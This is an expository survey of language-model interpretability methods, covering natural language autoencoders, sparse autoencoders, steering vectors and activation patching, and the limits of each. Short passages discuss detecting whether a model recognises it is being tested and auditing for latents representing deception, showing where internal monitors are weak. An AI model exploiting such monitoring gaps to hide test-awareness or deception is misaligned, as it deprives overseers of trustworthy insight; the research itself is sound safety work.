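Annotators then looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set came from the top of a list or was chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the coordinates and 82% of random directions, but for only 14% of the random sets. Across four collections of sentences, a coordinate had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Bolukbasi and colleagues call these coordinates neurons, but the coordinates are entries of the final-layer vector, not units of an MLP layer, so it isn't surprising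 that they showed patterns no more often than random directions.

Geometry partly explains this. The four collections occupy separate regions of activation space, and nearby sentences tend to be about similar things. The sentences in each region that are most extreme along any given direction therefore resemble each other. Similarly, Chile's northernmost towns are in the desert and Norway's are Arctic ports, but "north" doesn't mean "desert" or "Arctic".

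Some directions did have a more general meaning. In a given collection, about a quarter of the pairs of a coordinate and a common word showed a steady trend, meaning that the word became steadily more or less frequent along the coordinate. Only 1.9% of the pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections, but that is still far more than chance would produce.

Example texts show what makes a direction active, whereas the J-lens shows which words the direction makes the model likely to output. The two need not match. The "John" neuron, for example, has unrelated inputs but a single output. Gurnee and colleagues found that the two methods agreed for some directions from a sparse autoencoder and disagreed for others. One direction was active on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", and the J-lens gave "limit" in several languages, although the model was not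 about to output that word. Another was active on the first digit of a page range in academic citations, but its top J-lens words had nothing to do with page numbers.

Neither kind of label is more correct in general. Monitoring a model requires knowing which texts activate a direction, while changing its answers requires knowing how the direction affects later layers.

### When the readout is a language model

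A ranked list of tokens can't express a relationship such as who is blackmailing whom. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a readout that writes several short paragraphs instead. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation h in place of one token's embedding and writes a description z. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation as R(z). Training minimises the average of

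‖h − R(z)‖²

The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance in activations, where always guessing the average activation would explain none.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both parts on summaries of the text before each activation. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries, with instructions to imagine what a language model would be processing at that point. The NLAs' descriptions kept the summaries' style of short paragraphs with topic headings, so this format comes from the training and isn't evidence about the activation.

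The two parts might also have developed a private code, in which the wording carries information that a human reader would miss. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points or translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

But the descriptions often contained false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a particular source that the passage didn't mention. Claims were more often true if they were about the general theme rather than specifics, or if they recurred at neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Deleting a true claim usually damaged reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

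These tests cover claims about the text, which anyone can check, but claims about what the model is doing with the text are harder to judge. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description of a baking recipe that mentions dogs. The mention of dogs probably doesn't explain the model's computation, but we can't rule out that the model represented dogs for some reason, so we can't conclude that the description is false.

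The most serious worry is that the verbalizer adds content from its own knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could "perform inference beyond what the activation encodes". *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar question about such methods in general.

In one NLA experiment, the model under study had learned from fictional documents about an Oxford study of flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Some NLA descriptions named the Oxford study, although no document about it was in the NLA's training data. These descriptions helped automated investigators discover why the model behaved oddly. However, the verbalizer had started as a copy of that model, so it had already learned about the study and may have supplied the name from that earlier training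 instead of from the activations it was describing.

Descriptions from NLAs trained at a later layer didn't mention reward models. This suggests that the activation contributes something to the descriptions, since the verbalizer's own knowledge would presumably be available at either layer. A more direct test would be to give the verbalizer activations from a sister model that was never trained on the fictional documents. If the descriptions still named the study, the name would have come from the verbalizer.

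### Controls for a readout

Random directions are the simplest control. They would have revealed the problem with coordinate 221, because people found patterns in random directions just as often. As in audits of neurons, the judges shouldn't know which directions are random. The random directions should also share the general statistics of the real ones, as the rotated J-lens vectors do.

Another control is to test the label on new cases. A label for what activates a direction should predict activations on texts from a source that its writer, whether a person or a model, never saw, and a label for an effect should predict how the output changes. The baseline also matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLA descriptions revealed known facts, such as a user's occupation, but they note that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five of their tests.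 Those scores can show that one NLA is better than another, but not that an NLA reveals anything beyond what the text already does.

A second readout helps if it is likely to make different mistakes. Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with NLAs as ways to detect whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested. Their J-lens score measured how strongly "fictional" and "simulation" appeared relative to a hundred unrelated words. A position that the NLA method had flagged scored higher than an unflagged one about 85% of the time.

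This agreement is real but too weak for a reliable alarm, because the NLA method flagged only 198 of about 94,000 positions. If the scores of flagged and unflagged positions followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught half of the 198 would also catch about 6,500 others. Both methods also describe an activation in words the model associates with it, so they could share some errors. Agreement between example texts and the J-lens would be more convincing, because example texts depend on the layers before the activation and the J-lens depends on the layers after it, so they are less likely to make the same mistake.

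## Do sparse autoencoders find the model's own axes?

A readout describes in words a direction that a researcher already has. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also supplies the directions, learning thousands of them from a model's activations without a list of concepts. Many researchers hoped these would be the features the model itself uses.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

SAE's *encoder* turns an activation vector h into a longer list of numbers z, and its *decoder* tries to rebuild h from that list:

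z = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Each entry of z is a *latent*. The matching column of D, which has length one, is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. There are usually many times more latents than dimensions, but the function σ sets most of them to zero, and in most designs none can be negative. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z)

where S(z) penalises activity and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. In the original design, σ sets negative values to zero and S(z) is the sum of the latents. A *TopK* SAE has no such penalty and simply keeps the k largest latents for each activation. A *JumpReLU* SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent.

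Suppose the decoder has learned three directions for book reviews: "favourable" at (1, 0), "formal" at (0, 1) and "courteous praise" at (0.71, 0.71). The review at (3, 1) can be written as 3 units of favourable plus 1 of formal, for a penalty of 4. It can also be written as 2 units of favourable plus 1.41 of courteous praise, for a penalty of 3.41. Both descriptions reconstruct the review exactly, so the penalty favours the second. A TopK SAE with k = 2 allows either.

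### What carries over from factor rotation

Like Thurstone's simple structure, an SAE uses sparsity to choose between descriptions that fit equally well. Thurstone's rule makes the table of loadings sparse, whereas an SAE makes each activation use few latents, which in psychologists' terms makes the factor scores sparse. The SAE's decoder directions generally have nonzero entries in every coordinate of the residual stream. Thurstone's "radial streaks", which Rohe and Zeng later justified statistically, are therefore a closer precedent for SAEs than his rule about loadings.

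Unlike factor rotation, an SAE gives up some reconstruction accuracy for sparsity. If one latent should be 1, the original loss is lowest when that latent is 1 − λ/2, or 0.9 for λ = 0.2. An SAE also has more axes than dimensions, so it has to choose the coordinates as well as the axes.

Rotating an SAE's directions together with the residual stream leaves the loss unchanged, as it does for principal components. But stretching an axis gives errors along it more weight in the loss, so the directions depend on the choice of inner product.

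### When a sparse dictionary can be recovered

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, work out when two separately trained SAEs must agree. They build on the *restricted isometry property*, an older condition from signal processing:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

With a small δ, this condition means that latents that can be active together have nearly perpendicular directions. "Favourable" and "courteous praise" fail it badly, since one unit of the first minus one unit of the second has a squared length of 0.59, while two perpendicular directions would give 2. Checking every possible combination of latents is impractical, so Nelson and colleagues require the condition only for the latents that are active in any two activations from the data.

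They also require that no two latents always occur together, that some pairs of activations share only one given latent, and that the latents' values vary enough. If all this holds and the reconstruction error is small for practically every activation, the two SAEs have nearly the same directions and nearly the same latent values, up to order and sign. This agreement between runs doesn't show that the model uses the directions they find, although directions that change from run to run can hardly all be the model's own.

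Low error doesn't imply the other conditions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, who generated data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents at the correct sparsity. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any learned direction. With so many directions in so few dimensions, many wrong combinations come close to the right answer. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same setting, so the failure isn't inevitable, but nobody could have known from the reconstruction error alone that the other two designs had failed.

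A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations perfectly and still learn the wrong directions. Suppose a model represents "begins with S" and "is the word *short*" along perpendicular directions, each at strength 1. Reconstructing "short" takes a total activation of 2 with one latent for each direction, but only 1.41 with a single latent halfway between them. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a dictionary in which the latent for words beginning with S does not activate on "short". David Chanin and colleagues call this *absorption* and found this case in Gemma 2 2B. The latent for S looked accurate on most words, but on "short" another latent carried the information about the first letter.

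Minimizing the loss can also split a feature that has no parts. Shi and colleagues cite an example from Makelov and colleagues in which the data form two spherical clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two. A larger SAE that divides a concept into finer ones may therefore have found real distinctions, or it may only have found a way to lower the loss.

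### Same data, different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 latents, shared 42% of them. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 latents, shared 30%. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

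Latents without a counterpart were harder to interpret on average, but some had very good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its cosine similarity with its paired latent in the other SAE was only 0.10. Training only that other SAE would not have revealed that this latent was missing.

The shared latents are not accidents, since the best match for a random direction among 32,768 others in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.15. But a cosine of 0.7 is a generous threshold for calling two latents the same. It allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so "favourable" and "courteous praise" would count as one feature. This count would therefore not show the kind of disagreement about axes that occupied the psychologists.

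Agreement also depends on the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs overlapped less when they had more latents or more latents active at once, and overlapped more when they were trained longer. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2, again with the same data order. They compared only decoder directions, with the same threshold of 0.7, and found that a latent from one run reappeared in another about 75% of the time. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

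| Design | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (penalty on the sum) | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

More training reduced the share of unstable latents, but about 8% of the latents in the main TopK setting were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

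Two SAEs can learn similar directions and still activate different latents on the same input. Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries allow several equally accurate encoders. In their TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, matched directions had an average cosine of 0.81, but only 40% of the latents active in either SAE for a given activation were active in both. Each SAE had 40 active latents, so the two shared about 23. Allowing negative latents raised the overlap to 63%. A more powerful encoder gave the most accurate reconstructions and the least overlap, although on artificial data it had made separate runs agree almost perfectly. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that SAEs can function well without learning reproducible features.

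### Splitting and combining as the dictionary grows

Researchers choose how many latents an SAE has, and this choice changes what the latents mean. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-2 SAEs that had between 768 and 98,304 latents. They asked whether the set of latents was complete (no features missing) and whether each latent was atomic (not divisible into simpler ones).

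One way to test whether an SAE is complete is to add latents from a larger SAE to it. If a latent improves the reconstruction, it carries information that the smaller SAE missed. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in the SAE half its size. One of these responded to "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3.

Other latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents from a smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. An SAE with six latents can represent three colours and three shapes, with two latents active for each object. An SAE with nine latents can give each combination, such as "blue square", its own latent, so only one is active for each object. The larger SAE's activations are sparser, but it no longer has a latent for blue.

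They then trained a second SAE to reconstruct the first one's decoder directions. With 2,304 latents, it explained 55% of the variance in 49,152 directions, using about four latents for each. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts of an original latent, a language model identified that latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

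This is good evidence that the latents of large SAEs aren't atoms, but it doesn't show that the parts they break into are. The second SAE was also trained for sparsity, so it has the same biases. Nearly half of the variance remained unexplained, and a model may well use whatever is specific to Einstein when it recalls facts about him. Leask and colleagues analyzed the decoder directions but didn't test how GPT-2 uses them.

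### Designs with a geometry built in

Different encoders can detect different kinds of concept. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) examines the set of activations that switch each latent on. For the original and JumpReLU designs, this set is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose neutral reviews lie at 0 on the favourable axis, mildly positive ones at 1 and enthusiastic ones at 3. A latent that is active at 1 must also be active at 0 or 3, so no latent can be active for mild praise alone. Whether a TopK latent is active depends on the other latents, which allows more flexible boundaries, but TopK uses the same number of latents for simple and complicated concepts.

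Hindupur and colleagues built an alternative called SpaDE, in which each latent has a location and responds to activations near it. In a two-dimensional test with a cluster that no flat boundary could isolate, SpaDE scored a perfect 1 at identifying the cluster, while the original and JumpReLU latents scored at most 0.5. SpaDE also assumes something about what a concept is. It could give mild praise its own latent, whereas the other designs would treat it as a smaller amount of "favourable". Deciding which description is right requires some view of what counts as a concept, as well as data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) also distinguishes methods that treat concepts as directions from methods that treat them as points.

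Other designs are meant to improve consistency. A *Matryoshka* SAE requires the first part of its dictionary to reconstruct activations without the rest, so specialised latents later in the dictionary can't substitute for general ones. Shi and colleagues report that this reduced a measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 and lowered explained variance by two percentage points. The design imposes a hierarchy from general to specific, whether or not the model has one.

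*Archetypal SAE* (2025) constrains every decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations, and reports much better agreement between runs. However, *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) points out that the runs began with identical dictionaries, so they agreed perfectly before training. A fair test of consistency has to start the runs from different dictionaries, and under that condition the constraint did not bring them together any faster.

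### SAEs on random transformers

If SAEs find what a model has learned, they should find much less in a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, in some versions keeping the trained token embeddings. They also used the models' weights from before training. As a control, they kept the trained weights but gave each occurrence of a token a new random embedding.

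A language model wrote a description of each latent and then used that description to judge which highlighted tokens had activated the latent. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. But for the smallest model, the trained version scored noticeably better.

Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that text is already sparse, and random networks preserve this sparsity. If the input is x = Dz, where z has few nonzero entries, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves z the same, so an SAE may be able to find it. The second is that random networks make their inputs sparser. When Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through a small random network, SAEs could describe the output more sparsely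 than the input. They leave open which reason matters more. In the control, the weights were trained but a token no longer had a consistent embedding, and the good descriptions disappeared. This suggests that those descriptions rely mainly on the sparsity of the text.

In randomised models, most latents responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas the later layers of trained models had latents that responded to a wider variety of tokens. An average score does not show this difference, because a latent that responds only to "the" is easy to describe and scores well.

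A null model of this kind shows that a high score alone is not enough evidence of learned features. It can't show that a trained model's latents are meaningless, and Heap and colleagues explicitly say they don't claim this. It is also a milder test than the one used by Horn, who found hypothesised factors in random data. A random transformer given real text still receives all the text's structure, so an SAE can correctly find some of that structure, but it would be wrong to attribute it to the model's training.

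More demanding measures do distinguish trained models from random ones. Shi and colleagues report that latents from a model trained on chess games could be used to reconstruct the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for a random model. Linear probes scored 0.98, so the SAEs still missed some of what the trained model represented.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model, fixing its decoder directions at random and training only the rest. The descriptions of its latents scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE, so learning the directions made little difference on this measure.

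### In defence of a dictionary that isn't unique

Latents that recur across seeds are more likely to be real. To measure their importance, Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen stable latents and, separately, four times as many unstable ones. This more than made up for the unstable latents being active less than half as often. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. When the team trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, most of the stable latents disappeared, so recurrence helps distinguish a trained model from a random one, which automated descriptions fail to do.

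The unstable latents may not be noise either. Their directions differed between runs but lay largely in the same subspace, as if each run had found different axes for it. In artificial data where 20 of 100 true directions lay in a single plane, the latents for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but because of rotational indeterminacy, those for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The evidence is weaker in GPT-2, because the unstable latents spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, and a subspace that large would capture about 60% of the squared length of a random direction.

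Finding the same latent in separate training runs rules out an accident of the starting weights, but it doesn't rule out a bias from the loss, which is the same in every run. If absorbing "short" lowers the loss, separate runs will tend to absorb it, and the resulting latent will look stable.

Causal tests check whether the model uses a direction at all. Shi and colleagues describe one by Makelov and colleagues, in which GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Makelov and colleagues checked whether editing a few SAE latents changed the answer in the same way as changing the names in the prompt. SAEs trained on sentences of this type did nearly as well as directions built from labels, and those trained on general text did worse. SAEs with random decoder directions did much worse than trained ones, so learning the directions mattered here.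 However, a successful edit does not show whether another dictionary would have worked equally well.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a list of the features the model truly uses. Leask and colleagues similarly advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. This position is reasonable, but researchers then have to show that SAEs are useful. In one comparison that Shi and colleagues cite, ordinary linear probes beat probes built on SAE latents on average, even when labels were scarce or unreliable. SAEs are more attractive when a researcher doesn't yet know which concepts to label.

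A non-unique dictionary is most risky when an auditor is looking for a rare latent. Suppose each SAE training run has an even chance of learning a latent for some unusual form of deception. An auditor who trains one SAE and finds no such latent has little evidence that the model doesn't represent that deception. Pooling latents from five independent runs would help, since all five would miss it only about 3% of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from the most reproducible latents of many runs, and these reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary SAEs. But choosing latents for reproducibility could discard the rare one the auditor wants, and if the SAE's design or loss prevents it from learning that latent, more runs won't reveal it.

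## Can steering and patching show which direction carries a concept?

Researchers can test a candidate direction by changing activations along it and observing the output. *Steering* adds the same vector to every activation. *Patching* replaces part of an activation with the matching part from another input's activation. Either method can show that a direction affects the output, which a correlation can't. Showing that the direction carries the concept is harder, because many other directions may have the same effect.

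### Can behaviour single out a steering vector?

The most common steering vectors are differences of means. A researcher writes pairs of prompts that differ in one trait, such as formal and informal versions of a request, and records the activation vector h for each prompt at one layer. The steering vector is

v = average of h(formal) − average of h(informal)

While the model writes, the researcher replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength.

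Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can't single out v:

1. For small changes, steering has a roughly linear effect on the model's token scores. They change by αMv, where M contains the rate at which each score changes with each coordinate of h.
2. Some vector v₀ has no effect on the scores, so Mv₀ = 0.
3. Therefore M(v + v₀) = Mv, and v + v₀ steers the model exactly as v does. Since v₀ can have any length, infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v.

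In the book review example, the model's star rating equals the favourable coordinate. Steering along either (1, 0) or (1, 1) raises the rating by one star per unit, so the ratings can't show whether the steering vector means "favourable" or "favourable and formal".

The algebra is correct, but the second step may not hold, because it requires v₀ to have no effect on the scores for any prompt. M has a row for every token in the vocabulary but, in Llama-3.1-8B, only 4,096 columns, so there is no general reason for any direction to have exactly zero effect. M also differs between prompts, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may affect another. LayerNorm creates one direction that has no effect on any prompt, (1, 1, …, 1), but Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm. At their last layer, stretching an activation leaves the scores unchanged, so the activation's own direction has no effect,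 but that direction is different for every prompt.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of ineffective directions from how activations vary across 200 prompts. They found substantial variation along only 57 to 139 directions, and treated the rest as having no effect on the output. However, in any model, 200 activations can vary around their average along at most 199 directions. Pushing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary may also have a large effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions with little variation are the same as the ineffective ones.

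### How much did the equivalent vectors do?

Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct towards five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness) and used classifiers to score the resulting text on 100 prompts. They then added random vectors perpendicular to the steering vector v and measured how much the scores changed using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The average *d* was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, both below 0.2, the conventional threshold for a negligible effect. Two independent sets of 100 scores with no real difference would typically give about 0.11 by chance, so the added vectors had little or no detectable effect.

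This is weak evidence for the theory because the added vectors had length one while v kept its natural length. If v has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length one turns it by only about 6 degrees.

Another test used perpendicular vectors as long as v and measured the change in the token scores directly. Adding a perpendicular vector moved the scores 85–105% as far as v had in Qwen, and 54–84% as far in Llama. A direction with no effect would have given 0%. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress instead that adding a perpendicular vector changed the scores less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length, with ratios of 0.47 to 0.73. But replacing v is a bigger change, because the distance from v to a perpendicular vector of equal length is √2 times the length of v. Geometry alone therefore predicts a ratio of about 0.71, and the five ratios for Qwen lie between 0.67 and 0.73.

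Equivalence also means little unless both vectors change the model's behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath report that steering works reliably, but their values of *d* compare one steered model with another, and two vectors with no effect would also have a *d* near zero. In their most striking case, sentiment in Llama, the difference-of-means vector and the first principal component had a cosine of −0.54, yet their effects differed by a *d* of only 0.19. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the same analysis could have returned the opposite vector, with a cosine of +0.54. If the component affected sentiment, reversing it should reverse the effect. Comparing text steered by each vector with unsteered text would show whether both vectors changed sentiment or neither did.

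Some results count against equivalence. In one set of prompts, adding a perpendicular vector gave a *d* of about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to more variable classifier scores, but more variable scores make *d* smaller for the same difference in averages.

A weaker version of their claim is still convincing. A researcher who measures only one behaviour can't distinguish vectors that differ only in their other effects, and there may be a great many such vectors.

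### Does steering change the judgement or the answer's letter?

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, found a case in which the obvious name for a steering vector was wrong. They gave a model descriptions of social situations and had it label the behaviour in each as taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C), answering with the letter. They computed difference-of-means vectors from the activations just before the answer, and steering with these vectors changed the answers as intended.

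They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. If the vector towards "expected" represents that judgement, it should favour whichever letter now stands for "expected", but it mostly continued to favour C. Across four models and five new assignments, the average shift towards the original letter was between 3.0 and 4.1 in log-odds, where a shift of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20. The shift towards the original meaning ranged from −1.0 to 2.2.

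Reordering the rows showed that the answer's position on the page was not the main cause. The effect also carried over, more weakly, from C to Z when the options were X, Y and Z, and to 3 when they were 1, 2 and 3. When the researchers took the vector from the end of the scenario, before the answer options appeared, the effect on the letters fell by 98%.

The pattern had exceptions. Qwen followed the meaning more than the letter in the test that varied the rows and symbols, and so did all the models combined on another dataset about social norms. Steering can therefore change a judgement, but success in the original format doesn't show that it has done so.

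Gao and colleagues also provide better evidence that much of a steering vector may not matter for a given behaviour. They found a subspace of at most 16 dimensions in which small changes had the largest effects on the choice of letter. The part of the steering vector inside this subspace had 15% of the vector's squared length but produced 96% of its effect on that choice, while the rest produced about 1%. Replacing the rest would hardly have changed the measured result, though those directions could affect something else.

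Steering can affect multiple-choice answers and open-ended text differently. In two Llama 2 models, a published refusal vector greatly increased the multiple-choice score but did not make the models refuse more often in open-ended answers. A sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score but made open-ended answers more sycophantic.

### Readable directions that do not control behaviour

Sometimes a direction predicts a concept well, but steering along it barely changes the behaviour of interest. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied the tendency of people to take more risk after a loss that exists only on paper than after one they have settled. They computed a direction in Gemma 3 4B from 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether a gain or loss was settled. In 91% of new pairs, the settled version had the higher projection onto this direction. Yet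 steering along it did not change the median wager at any strength, and the average wager rose slightly whichever way they steered.

The lack of a reversal is weak evidence because the only negative push was small. On the prompts that asked for wagers, settled and unsettled versions naturally differed by about 137 units along the direction. The strongest positive push was 150 units, slightly more than this gap, but the negative push was 50, about a third of it. Walsh and Barkett also steered only one layer and one token position, and they limit their conclusion accordingly.

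There may have been no effect to reproduce. Within matched pairs, differences in projection hardly correlated with differences in wagers (r = 0.07). If Gemma's wagers don't depend on whether a loss is settled, no direction for that concept should control them. The direction can still represent the concept in other tasks. Pushing along it by 100 raised the share of scenarios the model classified as settled from 14% to 20%, though some prompts in that test accidentally repeated the instructions.

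The effects of other interventions depend strongly on direction, but these interventions don't reveal a direction that works in every context. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly in their original form but incorrectly when reworded. They took the difference between the activations for the two versions and added it to the output of one attention layer. This corrected 16 of 37 failures. Random directions of matched size corrected none in 148 attempts, and directions from other questions with the same correct letter corrected 10 in 148.

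However, of the 32 rewordings involved, 28 caused a failure in only one of four answer orders, and none caused one in all four. Hu and colleagues also calculated a new correction for each order. The experiment shows that the precise direction matters for a particular input, but not that the model has a general direction for being confused by rewording.

### Rotating the axes to fit a hypothesis

Another approach starts with an algorithm that the model might be using and searches for directions that match its variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS) for this purpose. For a single direction v of length one, DAS swaps information between two inputs by setting

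h(new) = h(base) + [v · h(source) − v · h(base)] v

where the dot is the ordinary inner product. The new activation has the source's projection onto v and otherwise matches the base. If v carries a variable in the hypothesised algorithm, the output should change as if that variable had taken its value from the source.

Geiger and colleagues use a network that computes "p and q" to show why the axes matter. True is 1 and false is 0. The network's two hidden units hold p and q rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if the units add up to more than 1.8. In the first input, p is false and q is true, so the units are (−0.34, 0.94). In the second, both are true, so the units are (0.60, 1.28). Copying p from the second input to the first should change the output to "true". But copying the first unit gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to only 1.54, so the output remains "false". If we first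 rotate the axes back by 20 degrees, each coordinate holds one variable. Copying the first coordinate then gives (0.60, 1.28) in the original units, and the output is "true".

DAS finds such a rotation by gradient descent, keeping the network's weights fixed and adjusting the axes so that as many swaps as possible have the predicted effect. The researcher usually chooses how many dimensions each variable gets, although a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns that number.

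The search in DAS resembles target rotation, which Horn used to find hypothesised factors in random data, so a good fit from such a search should be compared with a baseline. DAS has one advantage over target rotation, because it has to match the effects of interventions and not just a pattern of correlations. Swaps with the J-lens avoid the problem of searching for a good fit, since the researchers calculated the directions before running the swaps.

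Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that decides whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. In the first layer, swapping rotated coordinates had the predicted effect 100% of the time, compared with 73% for the best alignment with individual neurons and 50% for chance. A random baseline is especially important here because these figures come from the data used to fit the rotation. In small random networks, DAS stayed at chance, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-dimensional input, because there were more accidental structures to find.

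A subspace can get a perfect score and still be mislabeled. In a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Swapping it worked every time, but a second rotation split it almost perfectly into one part for each word. The layer was storing the two words, from which later layers could compute the relation. In the equality network, by contrast, a similar attempt to recover the first object from the equality subspace did no better than chance.

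DAS also doesn't choose axes within a subspace. If a variable occupies an eight-dimensional subspace, a swap replaces all eight coordinates together, so rotating the axes within that subspace doesn't change the result.

### The patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a successful patch can create a pathway that the model doesn't ordinarily use. Their example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

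h = (x, 0, x)  
output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit holds x but has no connection to the output. The second is connected but always zero. The third does the work.

Suppose we patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third unit. The hidden activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and their projections onto this direction differ by 4/√2. The patch therefore adds (2, 2, 0) to the activations for x = 1, which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output as for x = 5, as we would expect if the direction carried x.

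This happens because the patching formula uses v twice, first to measure how two activations differ and then to change one of them. The first unit supplies the difference, and the second supplies the effect on the output. Steering by a fixed amount uses v only to change the activation, so a component of v that has no effect on the output doesn't change the result.

In GPT-2's MLP layers, a single matrix maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 residual stream coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the layer's output. These dimensions form the matrix's *null space*, which is the same for every prompt.

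Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction in GPT-2 that stores which name came first in the Mary and John sentences it had to complete. They used DAS in the residual stream and in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task. They then removed the null-space part of each direction and repeated the patch.

| Patch | Reduction in preference for the correct name | Answers changed |
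|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| MLP direction | 47% | 4% |
| MLP direction without its null-space part | 14% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream direction | 141% | 75% |
| Residual stream direction without its null-space part | 128% | 63% |

A reduction above 100% reverses the preference. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a component that has no effect by itself, while the residual stream direction kept most of its effect.

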